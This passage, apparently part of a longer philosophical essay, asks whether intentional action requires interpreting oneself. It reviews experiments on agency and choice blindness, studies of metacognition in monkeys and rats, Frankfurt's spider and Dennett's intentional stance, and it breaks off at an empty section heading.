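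Laure Pisella and colleagues (2000) told people pointing at a target to stop if it jumped, but their hands followed it for at least 200 milliseconds. In another version, people pointed at a green target beside a red one, and the colours sometimes swapped as the movement began. Those told to stop made no automatic corrections, and those told to follow the green target took significantly longer to finish. Pacherie infers that changes of position trigger automatic corrections, while changes of colour need intentional control.

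These results count against any view on which a person must interpret each adjustment to her movements. They also show that guidance by feedback isn't enough for intentional action, because feedback guided people's hands towards the jumping target even when they had been told not to follow it. In Pacherie's solution, which uses her three levels of intention, errors that the lower levels can't fix pass upwards until the person becomes aware of them. Following Frankfurt, she holds that an action can be under intentional control even if conscious control never intervenes, as long as it would have intervened if needed. This resembles the version of the self-interpretation account that requires only a capability, and it handles Pat's habitual drive to work equally well. But the capability Pacherie requires is the ability to correct a movement. Someone who pulls a door and then pushes it has to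 register that pulling failed, but she doesn't have to classify the pull as her own decision.

Awareness of one's intentions matters more when people act together. Pacherie describes a study in which Herbert Clark and colleagues recorded pairs of people assembling a television stand. One pair, Ann and Burton, had not planned the job, so they kept proposing steps and accepting or amending them, sometimes just by handing over a tool. To do this, each had to know their own intentions and convey them to the other. Pacherie speculates that conscious control became established because it made such cooperation possible, and she calls her account a "creation myth" because it is hard to test. Even if it is true, it explains why people benefit from knowing their intentions, but Ann could still have built the stand on purpose by herself, with nobody to tell.

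## What do experiments show about how people interpret their own actions?

Ann and Burton each had to know what they intended in order to build the television stand together. Psychologists have studied how well people know their own intentions, often by deceiving them about what they had just done or chosen. The results could support any of three claims: that people interpret their own actions, that these interpretations can be false, or that interpreting an action helps to produce it. The strong version of the self-interpretation account depends on the third claim, which the best-known experiments hardly test.

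### The cursor and the swan

*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes an experiment for which Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley built a kind of Ouija board at the University of Virginia in the 1990s. A student and a secret accomplice of the experimenters sat at a table with their hands on a board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor around a screen full of small objects. Through headphones the student heard words that were supposedly distractions and music that was the cue to stop the cursor.

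On most trials the accomplice let the student choose where to stop. On four trials the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. The student then marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

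The 51 students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52 and the free ones 56. They rated forced stops higher when they had heard the object's name one or five seconds beforehand than when they heard it much earlier or just afterwards. Hearing the name doesn't seem to have made them steer towards the object. On free trials, they stopped an average of 7.6 cm from objects they had heard named and 7.8 cm from those they hadn't.

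Wegner concluded that people infer that they willed an action. According to Nahmias's (2005) summary of Wegner's theory, we experience a thought as causing an action if it comes immediately before the action and is consistent with it, and if we see no other likely cause. Wegner and Valerie Fuller also found that people can attribute their own actions partly to someone else. They asked students to answer easy yes-no questions on behalf of another person, whose fingers rested on theirs, by sensing that person's unconscious muscle movements. The other person heard no questions and made no relevant movements, yet the students answered correctly 87% of the time and attributed 37% of the influence on the answers to that person.

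The cursor experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The accomplice often failed to force the stop, which left only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing, and the effect of timing was only modestly significant. The rating scale also had no option for "the other person did it". The students' hands were on the board, so they may reasonably have thought that they and the accomplice had stopped the cursor together. That would be a mistake about their share in a joint action, not about whether a thought had moved their hand.

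Later work avoided some of these problems by using a different task. According to the review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, people in another of Wegner's experiments reported feeling agency over someone else's arm movements after receiving cues that matched the movements. This suggests that people interpret their own actions partly from circumstantial evidence, and sometimes get it wrong.

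Neither experiment shows what role interpretation has in producing an action. When the accomplice forced the cursor onto the swan, the student did not perform the action, so we can't infer from the student's interpretation of the stop what causes the actions that people do perform. Wegner compared the experience of conscious will to a magic trick. Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, argues that Wegner wanted to show only that the sense of agency is an unreliable guide to what caused an action, and that the many readers who took him to mean that intentions do nothing misread him.

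Wegner also thought that the feeling of having willed something alerts people to which events are probably their own doing. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* points out that whatever alerts someone has an effect on her. If a woman tells a friend what she is about to do because she is conscious of intending it, that consciousness has helped cause her to speak. Self-interpretation therefore has some influence on behaviour, but in this example it explains the announcement, not the intended action.

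### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

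The participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 cases (13%). Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed, the figure was at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some of the explanations could only have been about the wrong face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone said "she smiled" about a woman who looked solemn. Johansson and his colleagues called the effect "choice blindness".

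Other researchers have reproduced choice blindness, though how often people notice a switch depends a lot on the task. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants in Singapore who typed their explanations noticed 16.9% of switches immediately. The 60 participants in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* noticed 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, including those they reported afterwards. In *choice blindness in financial decision making*, 100 people made financial decisions and detected at most 37.2% of switches. When they missed a switch, most of their explanations still fitted their original preferences, so they usually hadn't lost track of what they had wanted.

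People may also notice a switch without saying so. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about one switch in ten at the time but more than half when asked later. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this in two computerised experiments. In the first, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs and were shown the wrong one on eight of 30 trials. They reported 56% of the switches at the time. When they were later told about the switches and asked to pick out the switched pairs, they identified 84%, including most of those they had not reported at the time. Their pupils also widened more after switches than after ordinary trials, whether or not they reported the switch.

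Ten of the 41 had never reported a switch during the experiment. Nine of those ten said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had just given reasons for the picture in front of them. So at least some people who seem blind to their own choices are being polite or doing what they think the task requires.

The second experiment used women's faces, as Johansson's had, and its 23 participants later identified only 20 of the 68 switches they hadn't reported. Their pupils widened after the unreported switches too, but pupils can respond to something odd before the person knows what it is. The new results therefore suggest that researchers have overestimated choice blindness, but not that it never happens. People may also be more reluctant to accuse an experimenter who hands them a photograph than to complain about a computer, or they may trust the photograph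 in their hand more than their memory.

The participants pointed to a face on purpose before anyone asked them why. A false explanation afterwards doesn't make the pointing unintentional, just as Davidson's poisoner could be wrong about his motive and still have poisoned Charles intentionally. Choice blindness is evidence that people can misinterpret their choices, but not that interpreting a choice is part of making it.

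### Comparing predictions with results

Wegner's theory describes an inference from thoughts and circumstances, whereas the comparator model starts from the control of movement, in which the brain compares the predicted results of its commands with the actual ones. *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action* (Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert, 2000) traces the representations of movement that people can be aware of to sensory signals from skin and muscles and to the stream of commands sent to the motor system. The simplest form of the comparator model adds that the more closely the prediction matches what a person then feels and sees, the more strongly she experiences the movement and its result as her own doing.

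Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, used the model to explain several disorders as failures of different components. People with delusions of control, which can occur in schizophrenia, believe that an outside force is making their movements. On this explanation, they form an intention and make the movement they intended, but they aren't properly aware of the prediction, so the movement feels as if it came from elsewhere. People with an anarchic hand, usually after brain damage, find that the hand does things they don't want it to do, such as grabbing objects. They correctly notice that its movements don't match their intentions.

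Both conditions have counterparts in the kitchen robot. An anarchic hand resembles the short in the cable, where the monitor correctly classes the signal as a fault. A delusion of control is like the case where the planner sends the release signal but the planner's report never reaches the monitor, so the monitor wrongly classes the action as not the robot's own.

Researchers dispute the details of these explanations. Some attribute the anarchic hand to damage in frontal regions of the brain, which then fail to suppress the wrong actions when nearby objects prompt competing ones. According to *Alien limb syndrome*, this account has trouble explaining patients whose damage lies further back. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* objects more generally that the comparator mainly adjusts commands before a movement has its effects, which is different from working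 out afterwards who caused them. A brain could adjust its commands well without identifying whose action it was.

Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, tried to separate what people predict from what they want. In each of two experiments, 16 people made a quick stroke with a pen to send an invisible cursor into a target on a screen. A cloth hid their arm. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but after some strokes that landed near the target's edge, the computer showed the wrong colour. People then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour.

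People felt more responsible for a green target than for a red one, whether or not their stroke had been good enough. If this feeling depended on a prediction from motor commands, people who made a bad stroke would expect red, and so would feel more responsible for a red target than for a falsely green one. The statistical comparison in the first experiment favoured goals over predictions by a factor of 3.56 × 10¹¹⁶, but this figure comes from many ratings by very few people, so it doesn't justify that much confidence about people in general.

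Schreiner and colleagues allowed larger misses in the second experiment and reached the same conclusion. This addresses a possible defense of the comparator model, that the brain can't predict a stroke finely enough to tell a hit from a near miss. It is harder to rule out that people were taking credit for success and disowning failure when they gave their ratings.

An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) arranged for people to get the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action. The participants very confidently rejected it. If matching the goal were all that mattered, they should have accepted it. But Schreiner and colleagues count moving in a certain way among an agent's goals, and in their own experiment they hid participants' arms so that people would have little evidence of a wrong movement. On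 this reading, a person feels that she did something when, as far as she can tell, the movement and its result match her goals.

This would make the sense of agency a poor way to detect deviant causal chains like the climber's, where what happens matches what the agent wanted.

Some psychologists have looked for a measure that doesn't depend on ratings. One candidate is "intentional binding", in which people judge the interval between an action and its outcome to be shorter when the action was intentional. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2019 that the judged interval also shrinks without an intentional action. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected a statistical artefact, changed how they presented the intervals, and found that the judged interval shrank more when people acted than when they didn't. They also failed to replicate the 2019 study. The review *Beyond Cortical Signatures*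 treats the effect as contested, so researchers can't yet use it to determine which movements people take to be their own.

### Carruthers's theory

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks these errors reveal that people always learn about their own decisions by interpretation. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that each of us has one faculty for understanding minds, which evolved for understanding other people. It can use only sensory information, which he takes to include what we see and hear, the feel of our bodies, our emotions, mental images and inner speech. Beliefs, intentions and decisions are not sensory, so the faculty has to infer them from such cues, in ourselves as in others. In his view, we know our own minds better than other people's mainly because we have more cues, such as our inner speech. We don't notice that we are interpreting, because the process is fast and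 unconscious.

One of Carruthers's main examples comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain. When experimenters flashed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, he got up. When they asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The word had not reached his left hemisphere, which controls speech, yet that hemisphere produced an intention that would explain the behaviour, and he sincerely believed the explanation. Carruthers argues that because false explanations feel just like knowledge, we have no good reason to think that true ones come from a more direct source.

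The best reply accepts the errors but denies that they show how self-knowledge normally works. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed that people have a simple mechanism for detecting their own beliefs and intentions, and a separate capacity for explaining behaviour. On their account, people fall back on explanation when detection can't help, for instance when asked about hidden causes. The patient's left hemisphere had no access to what had started the walk, so the patient's explanation could only be a guess. Someone who has just decided to put the kettle on can detect that intention. The reply also fits the fact that people often know what they are about to do without having said anything to themselves or pictured doing it.

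Carruthers answers that people in this situation may be interpreting cues too quickly to notice, and that one mechanism is simpler than two. This simplicity counts for less if the errors occur mainly in special conditions, as the recent work on choice blindness suggests. But that work doesn't refute his theory. People who remembered which photograph they had chosen had seen it and pressed a key, so they had sensory evidence of their choice. A better test would need decisions that leave no such evidence, and it is hard to check what people say about such decisions.

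Even if Carruthers is right, his theory explains how people know about their decisions, not how they make them. On his view, the real decision is unconscious and the interpretation comes later, which counts against the strong version of the self-interpretation account. He also denies that silently telling oneself "I'll put the kettle on" is a decision, because a decision should settle what one will do. The silent sentence leads to action only with the help of something else, such as a desire to do what one takes oneself to have decided.

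This last step still gives the strong version some support. If a person hears her inner speech, takes it for a decision, and acts because she wants to stick to her decisions, then interpreting herself has helped to produce the action. This is close to Velleman's picture of someone who does what she expects herself to do. But it covers only actions that come about through inner speech or something like it, and Carruthers would say people decide many things without it.

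### Does interpreting an action help to produce it?

Research on movement errors gives the most direct evidence about what guides an action as it happens. In the pointing experiments that Pacherie used, people's hands corrected course before they could report the change, and even when they had been told to stop. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* describes the standard view that comparators normally detect and correct small errors without the person's awareness. Only large discrepancies reach awareness and affect the feeling of having caused the movement. So the comparison that steers a hand seems to run continuously, while people seem to judge whose movement it is mostly when something goes badly wrong. The comparison by itself is the same kind of feedback that the robot's gripper motor uses.

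The same paper describes patients who are paralysed on one side after a stroke but don't know it. When asked to move the paralysed arm, some claim to be moving it while it lies still. They may well be trying to move it, but believing that they are acting isn't enough to produce a movement.

If interpreting one's actions helps to produce them, people who interpret their actions badly should also act less well. Christopher Frith and John Done tested something close to this in 1989 with a video game that hid the results of players' movements. People with schizophrenia who felt that outside forces controlled them were worse at correcting their errors than patients without such experiences. This supports a link between monitoring movements and controlling them, but the comparator model suggests a simpler explanation than self-interpretation. If the brain can't properly use predictions, people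 will lose both early warning of their errors and the usual feeling of being in control, even if that feeling plays no part in correcting errors.

People can also act in an organised way while misattributing their actions. *Timing of the Sense of Volition in Patients With Schizophrenia* notes that patients whose self-monitoring seems impaired can still make normal, coordinated movements, though they benefit less from prediction. Suppose a man who wants tidy hair combs it while believing that a machine is moving his arm. The strong version implies that he isn't combing his hair on purpose, since he doesn't take the movement to come from his own decision. But his desire and skill seem to be guiding the comb, so a causal theorist will say that he is combing it on purpose.

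A defender could reply that the man might have recognised his decision when he reached for the comb, and lost track of it only once his arm was moving. The disorder could then have spoiled his later interpretation but not the earlier one that the strong version needs. Studies based on patients' reports of how a movement felt can't rule this out. The defender could also accept that his combing isn't fully intentional. The man would agree, and on Anscombe's view someone who sincerely denies that he is doing something isn't doing it intentionally. So the case shows that planning and skilled movement can survive a badly wrong self-interpretation, but people who disagree about intentional action will describe the case differently.

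The best experimental evidence that self-interpretation affects behaviour comes from studies of what people do next. In the Singapore study, people who explained a choice they hadn't made came to prefer the option they had been led to believe they chose. The shift lasted for minutes, but not for days or weeks. Vogel and colleagues found that people who wrongly rejected an outcome they had wanted also changed their later preferences. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes a stronger result, a lasting shift in people's attitudes after experimenters switched their answers to a survey about moral questions. Moral views may be more open to lasting change than preferences for faces, perhaps because an argument for a view is easier to remember and repeat.

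In these experiments, a false belief about an earlier choice influenced a later one. This is good evidence for the modest claim that people's understanding of themselves shapes their conduct over time, as with the woman who keeps going to evening classes because she wants to become a nurse. It isn't evidence that the earlier choice depended on being interpreted, because the interpretation came afterwards and described a choice that was never made.

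To test the strong version, an experimenter would have to change how people classify a decision after they make it but before they move, without changing their goal, their plan or their control of the movement. If people who mistook their own decision for an outside prompt then stopped or moved differently, the classification would be helping to produce the action. If they moved just as before, that would be evidence against the strong version. The experiment would be very difficult, because almost anything that makes people doubt that a decision is theirs is also likely to make them reconsider it.

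## Can animals and young children act intentionally without interpreting themselves?

A creature that acted on purpose but never classified its own internal events would count against the self-interpretation account. A cat stalking a bird seems to be such a creature. She creeps forward, freezes when the bird looks up, and goes round a bush to stay hidden. Few people would deny that she does this on purpose or claim that she sorts her internal events into decisions, reflexes and faults. The same is true of a one-year-old who crawls across a room to get a ball.

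O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a cat that gives up stalking a pigeon when a large dog approaches, retreats to lie in the sun, and watches whether the dog moves away. O'Brien stipulates that the cat doesn't judge that the dog is a reason to retreat, choose between options, or think about itself. She contrasts it with a hungry child who makes such judgments and choices and thinks about herself. The child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, and decides to leave the apple because it belongs to the friend.

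O’Brien suggests that both are intentional agents, and proposes roughly these minimum conditions:

- The agent can behave purposefully, and its own states, which are about things in the world, guide what it does.
- It has desires or something like them, updates its information rationally, and can adjust when it meets an obstacle. A bee that kept flying at nectar behind an impassable barrier would fail this condition.
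- It has some independence from the desires that biology or a designer gave it.
- The agent itself, and not just some part of it, controls its behaviour.
- More tentatively, there is something it is like to be the agent, and how things feel to it affects what it does.

Self-interpretation is not part of any of these conditions. The independence condition comes closest, because it requires that an agent be able to suppress a desire without its immediate surroundings determining that it will. The cat's retreat doesn't show that she can do this, since the dog caused it. But an agent with this ability might still suppress a desire without classifying it as a desire.

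O'Brien defends these conditions partly by arguing that they pick out a useful category. A category that included both bees and adult humans would be too varied to support many interesting generalisations, whereas cats, children and adults are all moved by how things strike them, for instance as delicious or frightening. A defender of the self-interpretation account could prefer a narrower category, but would then have to explain what the cat is doing if she isn't stalking the bird intentionally.

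### Frankfurt's spider

In 1978 Harry Frankfurt raised a similar problem with a much simpler animal. A spider moves its legs when it walks across its web, but not when someone else moves them for it. Frankfurt's explanation was that when the spider walks, the spider itself guides the movement, and not just some mechanism inside it. When the light fades, a mechanism in a person's eyes widens her pupils, and this serves a purpose, but she doesn't widen them herself.

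*Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* reconstructs his reasoning as an argument about intentions:

1. A spider does some things, while others merely happen to it.
2. The difference between doing and happening is the same for people as for spiders.
3. A spider has no intentions and doesn't deliberate.
4. So intentions can't explain the difference for spiders.
5. So they can't explain it for people either.

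Replacing "intentions" with "self-interpretation" gives us an argument against the self-interpretation account. It also avoids a difficulty with the third step. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* describes *Portia*, a spider that hunts spitting spiders. To stay out of its prey's line of fire, *Portia* takes a planned detour and attacks from behind. *Portia* may well have intentions, but a spider could plan a route without classing the plan as its own.

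The argument is weaker against a theory of *intentional* action, because Frankfurt contrasts moving with being moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes his spider's behaviour as purposeful activity, which it distinguishes from intentional action. A defender of the theory could accept that spiders and people both guide their movements, but argue that only some guided movements are intentional.

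But Frankfurt's spider example still poses a problem for the argument that led to the self-interpretation account. According to that argument, a movement is the agent's own doing only if the agent classifies its internal events. If the spider's walking is its own doing, something else must make it so, and the same thing might make people's movements their own. Frankfurt's followers have tried to identify it by explaining, without citing mental states as causes, how agents control their movements. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that the explanations proposed so far are problematic, so the self-interpretation account doesn't yet have a fully developed rival.

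### Reasons that work in only one setting

Animals may be able to act for reasons of their own even if they lack the concepts needed to think about reasons. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that they can have reasons without general concepts, by which she means the ability to take a piece of information apart and recombine its elements in any context. A monkey might see that A dominates B and that B dominates C, and work out that A dominates C, yet be unable to work out which of three trees has the most fruit from similar comparisons. Hurley calls such limited abilities "islands of practical rationality".

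Hurley holds that an animal's reasons are its own if it meets two conditions. It must be able to try different means to the same end and use the same means for different ends, and it must be able to make mistakes. A thermostat meets a simple version of the first condition, since its output depends on both the target temperature and the current one. It fails the second because nothing about its workings makes it true that it is pursuing one target badly rather than another target well. Hurley thinks an animal can make such mistakes because it has more complex forms of control and evolution has given those forms functions. She admits that she has no conclusive argument for this, but points out that it is just as hard to explain what makes something a mistake when the agent has concepts.

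One of her examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee whom Sarah Boysen had taught to use the numerals 1 to 4. Sheba could point to either of two dishes of sweets. Another chimp got the sweets in the dish she pointed to, and she got the rest. She kept pointing to the larger amount, and so got the smaller one. When Boysen put numerals in the dishes instead, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number more often than chance, and so got more sweets. When Boysen put sweets back in the dishes, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger amount.

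Young children can have similar trouble. James Russell and colleagues let children point to one of two boxes with windows that only the child could see through. If the child pointed to the box with chocolate in it, the experimenter took the chocolate. Children under three kept pointing to that box anyway. In a later study, three-year-olds did better when they had an ally or used an arrow on a dial instead of a finger, though not on the first trial.

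Self-interpretation might have helped Sheba with the sweets, by letting her notice that the sight of them was drawing her hand and allow for it. But the numerals apparently helped without her having to notice anything about herself. Hurley thinks they made a reason available to Sheba, though they may only have made an impulse easier to resist. In a later experiment with one dish of sweets and one numeral, three of five chimps did as well as they had with two numerals. Hurley takes this to favour her reading, because a real sweet should be harder to resist when the alternative is an inedible numeral.

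Hurley's claim is about what animals can do, not how they are built. She says that if brains turned out to be a "reliable but interpretatively inscrutable bowl of spaghetti", this wouldn't threaten their owners' rationality. If she is right, a designer could study how an animal acts for reasons, but couldn't take the lack of a particular component as proof that the animal has no reasons.

### Animals that decline a test

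Some experiments suggest that animals might interpret themselves, contrary to what the objection from animals assumes. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested whether monkeys can tell if they have forgotten something. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes the procedure. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen, and after a delay it could take a memory test or decline it, though on some trials it had to take the test. Touching the right picture in the test earned it a food it liked, and touching a wrong one earned it nothing. Declining the test always earned it a less attractive food.

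A monkey that can tell whether it remembers should decline memory tests more often after long delays. It should also do better on tests it chooses than on tests it has to take, since the compulsory ones include some it would have declined. Crystal reproduces one monkey's results, which show both patterns.

Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, adapted the design for rats. A rat heard a noise and had to press one lever if it was short (2 to 3.62 seconds) and another if it was long (4.42 to 8 seconds). A correct answer earned six pellets, declining the test earned three, and a wrong answer earned none. The three rats whose results Crystal shows declined hard tests more often than easy ones. Their accuracy also fell more steeply as the tests got harder when they could not decline.

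The rewards make these results hard to interpret. A rat that guesses between two levers earns an average of three pellets (0.5 × 6), the same as it gets for declining. Declining can't earn it more food on average unless it would do worse than chance, though it might prefer a certain reward to a gamble. According to a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, *metacognition in the rat*, five of the eight rats tested never declined. The other three declined 15%, 70% and 45% of the hard tests, and 0%, 40% and 20% of the easy ones. Even if these three were monitoring themselves, they are a small sample for a claim about rats in general.

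There is also a simpler explanation, which J. David Smith and colleagues modelled in 2008. For the rats, it works roughly like this:

1. A noise gives the rat an impression of its length, which may be slightly wrong.
2. The tendency to answer "short" is strongest for the shortest impressions and falls off exponentially as they get longer. The tendency to answer "long" falls off in the same way from the other end.
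3. The tendency to decline is low but constant, because declining always earns some food.
4. The rat does whatever it has the strongest tendency to do.

For impressions in the middle of the range, both answers are weak, so the rat declines. It therefore mostly takes tests where its impression was clear, and it gets more of these right. When it can't decline, it also has to answer from unclear impressions, and it makes more mistakes. The model produces both patterns although nothing in it represents the rat as unsure.

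Crystal came to think that models like this one undermine his own conclusion about rats. He and Foote showed that a version with fading memories also predicts Hampton's results, including those for new delays and for trials where the monkey had seen no picture. Mike Le Pelley has reproduced the main patterns with a model based on associative learning.

Other researchers think the simple explanations fall short. Smith and Michael Beran helped to devise the 2008 model, but in *Animal Metacognition* (2009) they and their colleagues argue that associative mechanisms explain some of the important results poorly. Another worry is that monkeys trained for a long time on one type of test might merely learn which trials to avoid. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, addressed this by checking whether monkeys would decline appropriately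 in several new types of test. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories, and Hampton (2019) holds that some of this monitoring appears to rest on introspection. Crystal wants researchers to write down a model of metacognition as explicit as the simple models, and then look for an experiment whose results only the metacognitive model predicts.

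The evidence for rats is weaker and mixed. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them much more often when a task required information available only there. In *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, a pilot study of another task, none of the four rats sought information in advance.

If the monkeys do monitor their memories, they interpret themselves in a fairly full sense. They distinguish strong memories from weak ones, can get this wrong, and use the result, which is more than a gripper motor does with its feedback. But the self-interpretation account concerns decisions and movements, and a monkey could know that it has forgotten a picture but be unable to tell its decisions from its reflexes. A monkey also touches the screen to get food on compulsory tests, when monitoring its memory can't affect whether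 it takes the test. If the simple models explained every experiment, few people would conclude that monkeys never touch a screen on purpose.

### Denying that animals act intentionally

A defender of the account could say that cats and infants only seem to act intentionally. Davidson offers some support, since he held that having beliefs and desires requires language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others think we can ascribe such states to animals when doing so best explains their behaviour. Kim Sterelny has argued that a simpler drive can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a desire can, so it is sometimes hard to tell whether a desire is the best explanation.

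If Davidson was right that cats have no beliefs or desires, the cat doesn't act intentionally on the causal theory either, so his view doesn't support the self-interpretation requirement over that theory. If the cat does have beliefs and desires, a defender of the requirement must exclude her solely because she doesn't classify her internal events. Yet "she went round the bush to stay hidden" seems to explain a cat's behaviour in the same way as a human hunter's.

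Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine suggest that even rats act for goals. The researchers trained rats to press a lever for sugar solution, then made the rats ill so that they became averse to it. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, reports that when a rat was returned to the lever, it at first pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar, and stopped after coming across the sugar again. Butterfill suggests that the rat still wanted sugar at first because it didn't know it had become averse to it.

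The continued pressing isn't strong evidence of a goal, since rats pressing out of blind habit would also continue. Hurley reports that rats pressed less if they had encountered the sugar again *before* the test, which is stronger evidence. They also press less when pressing no longer brings food. So their pressing seems to depend both on what they want and on whether pressing will get it. On Butterfill's reading, these rats pressed the lever in order to get sugar, even though they knew little about their own tastes.

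Denying that young children act intentionally is even harder to defend. Suppose a toddler reaches for a ball, and a year later, having learned to recognise her own decisions, reaches for it again in the same way. Anyone who thinks intentional action requires self-interpretation has to say that only the later reach is intentional. She may cope better with mishaps by then, but most people would say that she was trying to get the ball both times.

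### Granting animals a simpler self-interpretation

The defender could instead say that the cat does interpret herself in a basic way, through what Hurley calls "perspectival self-consciousness". When an animal turns its head to the right, it expects stationary objects to shift left in its view. If an object stays in the same place in its view, the animal sees it as moving. The animal therefore keeps track of which changes in its view come from its own movements. This tracking can go wrong, as when a person whose eye muscles are paralysed tries to move her eyes and the world seems to jump.

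This ability has an advantage over memory monitoring because it concerns the animal's own movements. But it distinguishes those movements from events outside the animal, whereas the account requires a distinction between decisions and other internal events. An animal could compensate for a turn of its head without registering whether it had turned by choice or by reflex. The ability is also so common among animals that see and move that, if it were enough, the account would be much less demanding than it first appeared.

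Planning may require something closer to self-interpretation. Hurley notes that an animal using internal predictions just to speed up a practised movement needn't know it is doing so. But an animal that simulates alternatives to choose between them has to keep track of what it is only simulating. Otherwise *Portia* might treat an imagined detour as one it had already made. Such an animal would, in effect, sort its internal events into actions it is considering and actions it is carrying out.

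This would be a real form of self-interpretation, but only animals that plan would need it. A cat that pounces as soon as a bird lands beside her may not have considered anything first, and she still seems to pounce on purpose. The reply also makes whether ordinary behaviour is intentional depend on unsettled science. We couldn't say whether cats hunt on purpose until we had experiments on simulation in cats.

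### Limiting the account to one kind of action

Butterfill suggests a way to keep part of the account by distinguishing two kinds of purposive action. Some actions happen because they are reasonable ways to achieve a purpose, though the agent isn't aware of the reasons for them. Others happen partly because the agent is aware of the reasons for them. In his example, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows her purpose, but not why a kiss should console him. Once she has worked that out, she carries on kissing him, now partly because she finds it reasonable.

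His argument starts from a dispute about what makes something an agent's reason. In one example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any kind, so either fact could be his reason. "Mentalists", among whom Butterfill counts Davidson and Velleman, think Ashwin's state of mind determines which it is. "Teleologists", such as Ruth Millikan and Rowland Stout, think it depends on the conditions under which his action would normally achieve its purpose. For Millikan, these are the conditions that explain why similar actions succeeded in the past.

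Butterfill thinks each side is right about one kind of action. He argues that a belief can move someone without supplying a reason. A man might want a subordinate's good opinion and think that favouritism doesn't impress rich people. His belief that she is rich might still cause him to favour her, and he may be unable to stop himself, but her wealth isn't his reason for doing so. A state of mind can therefore determine an agent's reasons only if the agent sees them *as* reasons. Rats probably can't do this, so we need the Teleologist's account to explain the rat's lever-pressing.

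Butterfill describes an action that the Teleologist can't explain. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. He has a purpose, but he is irrational by his own standards. On the Teleologist's view, an agent's reasons are conditions for the action's success, so they always favour the action. The fact that Ayesha won't be impressed therefore can't be one of Tom's reasons, and the theory leaves out what makes him irrational.

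The example shows that we judge Tom by reasons he is aware of. It shows less clearly that awareness of reasons changes what people do, because Tom knew of a reason not to overtake and overtook anyway. O'Brien's child, who leaves the apple because she thinks taking it would be wrong, illustrates this better.

A defender could use Butterfill's distinction to limit the self-interpretation account to actions done from awareness of reasons. The cat, the rat and the toddler could then act on purpose without being counterexamples. This seems the most plausible of the three replies, and it resembles Velleman's admission that his theory describes only the most reflective kind of action. But it needs a further argument, because being aware of a reason isn't the same as classifying an internal event. Ayesha works out why a kiss would console Tom, not whether a decision of hers caused the kiss.

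The limit also excludes much of what adults do. In another of Butterfill's examples, people see that the last bus is about to leave and start running. They may not know whether they hope to reach it in time or hope that the driver will see them and wait. They are still running on purpose, so the limited account can't explain what makes their running different from a stumble, or the cat's pounce different from a sneeze.

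## Can intention be read off behaviour, whatever the architecture?

An onlooker who sees people running for the last bus can tell that they want to catch it without looking inside their heads. If behaviour is always enough, the disputes about causes, self-knowledge and self-interpretation make no difference to whether someone acts intentionally. But very different machinery can produce the same behaviour, and with a little ingenuity one can find a goal behind almost any behaviour.

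### Belief without special machinery

Dennett imagined a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way it will go by crediting it with beliefs about the cat and the cheese and desires to eat and avoid danger. He thought this method would work even on a distant planet whose inhabitants were nothing like us. If natural selection had shaped them, an explorer could work out what they needed and what information would help them get it, and so what they probably wanted and believed.

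In a later essay, "True Believers", Dennett argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system that this strategy predicts reliably. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a human body would not need the strategy, but Dennett thought they would miss a real pattern. For example, a stockbroker can order the same shares by phone or by letter, and the movements involved have little in common except that they all place the order.

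This theory requires no particular architecture, but the system must be able to use its information. Someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read has its information only in a weak sense, which Dennett said isn't enough for belief.

A weakness of the method is that we have to work out beliefs and desires together. If the mouse runs towards the cat, it may not have seen the cat, or it may have seen the cat and not wanted to live. Dennett relied on the mouse's evolutionary needs to rule out the second reading. A machine with an unknown purpose has no such needs to appeal to.

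### The giant table

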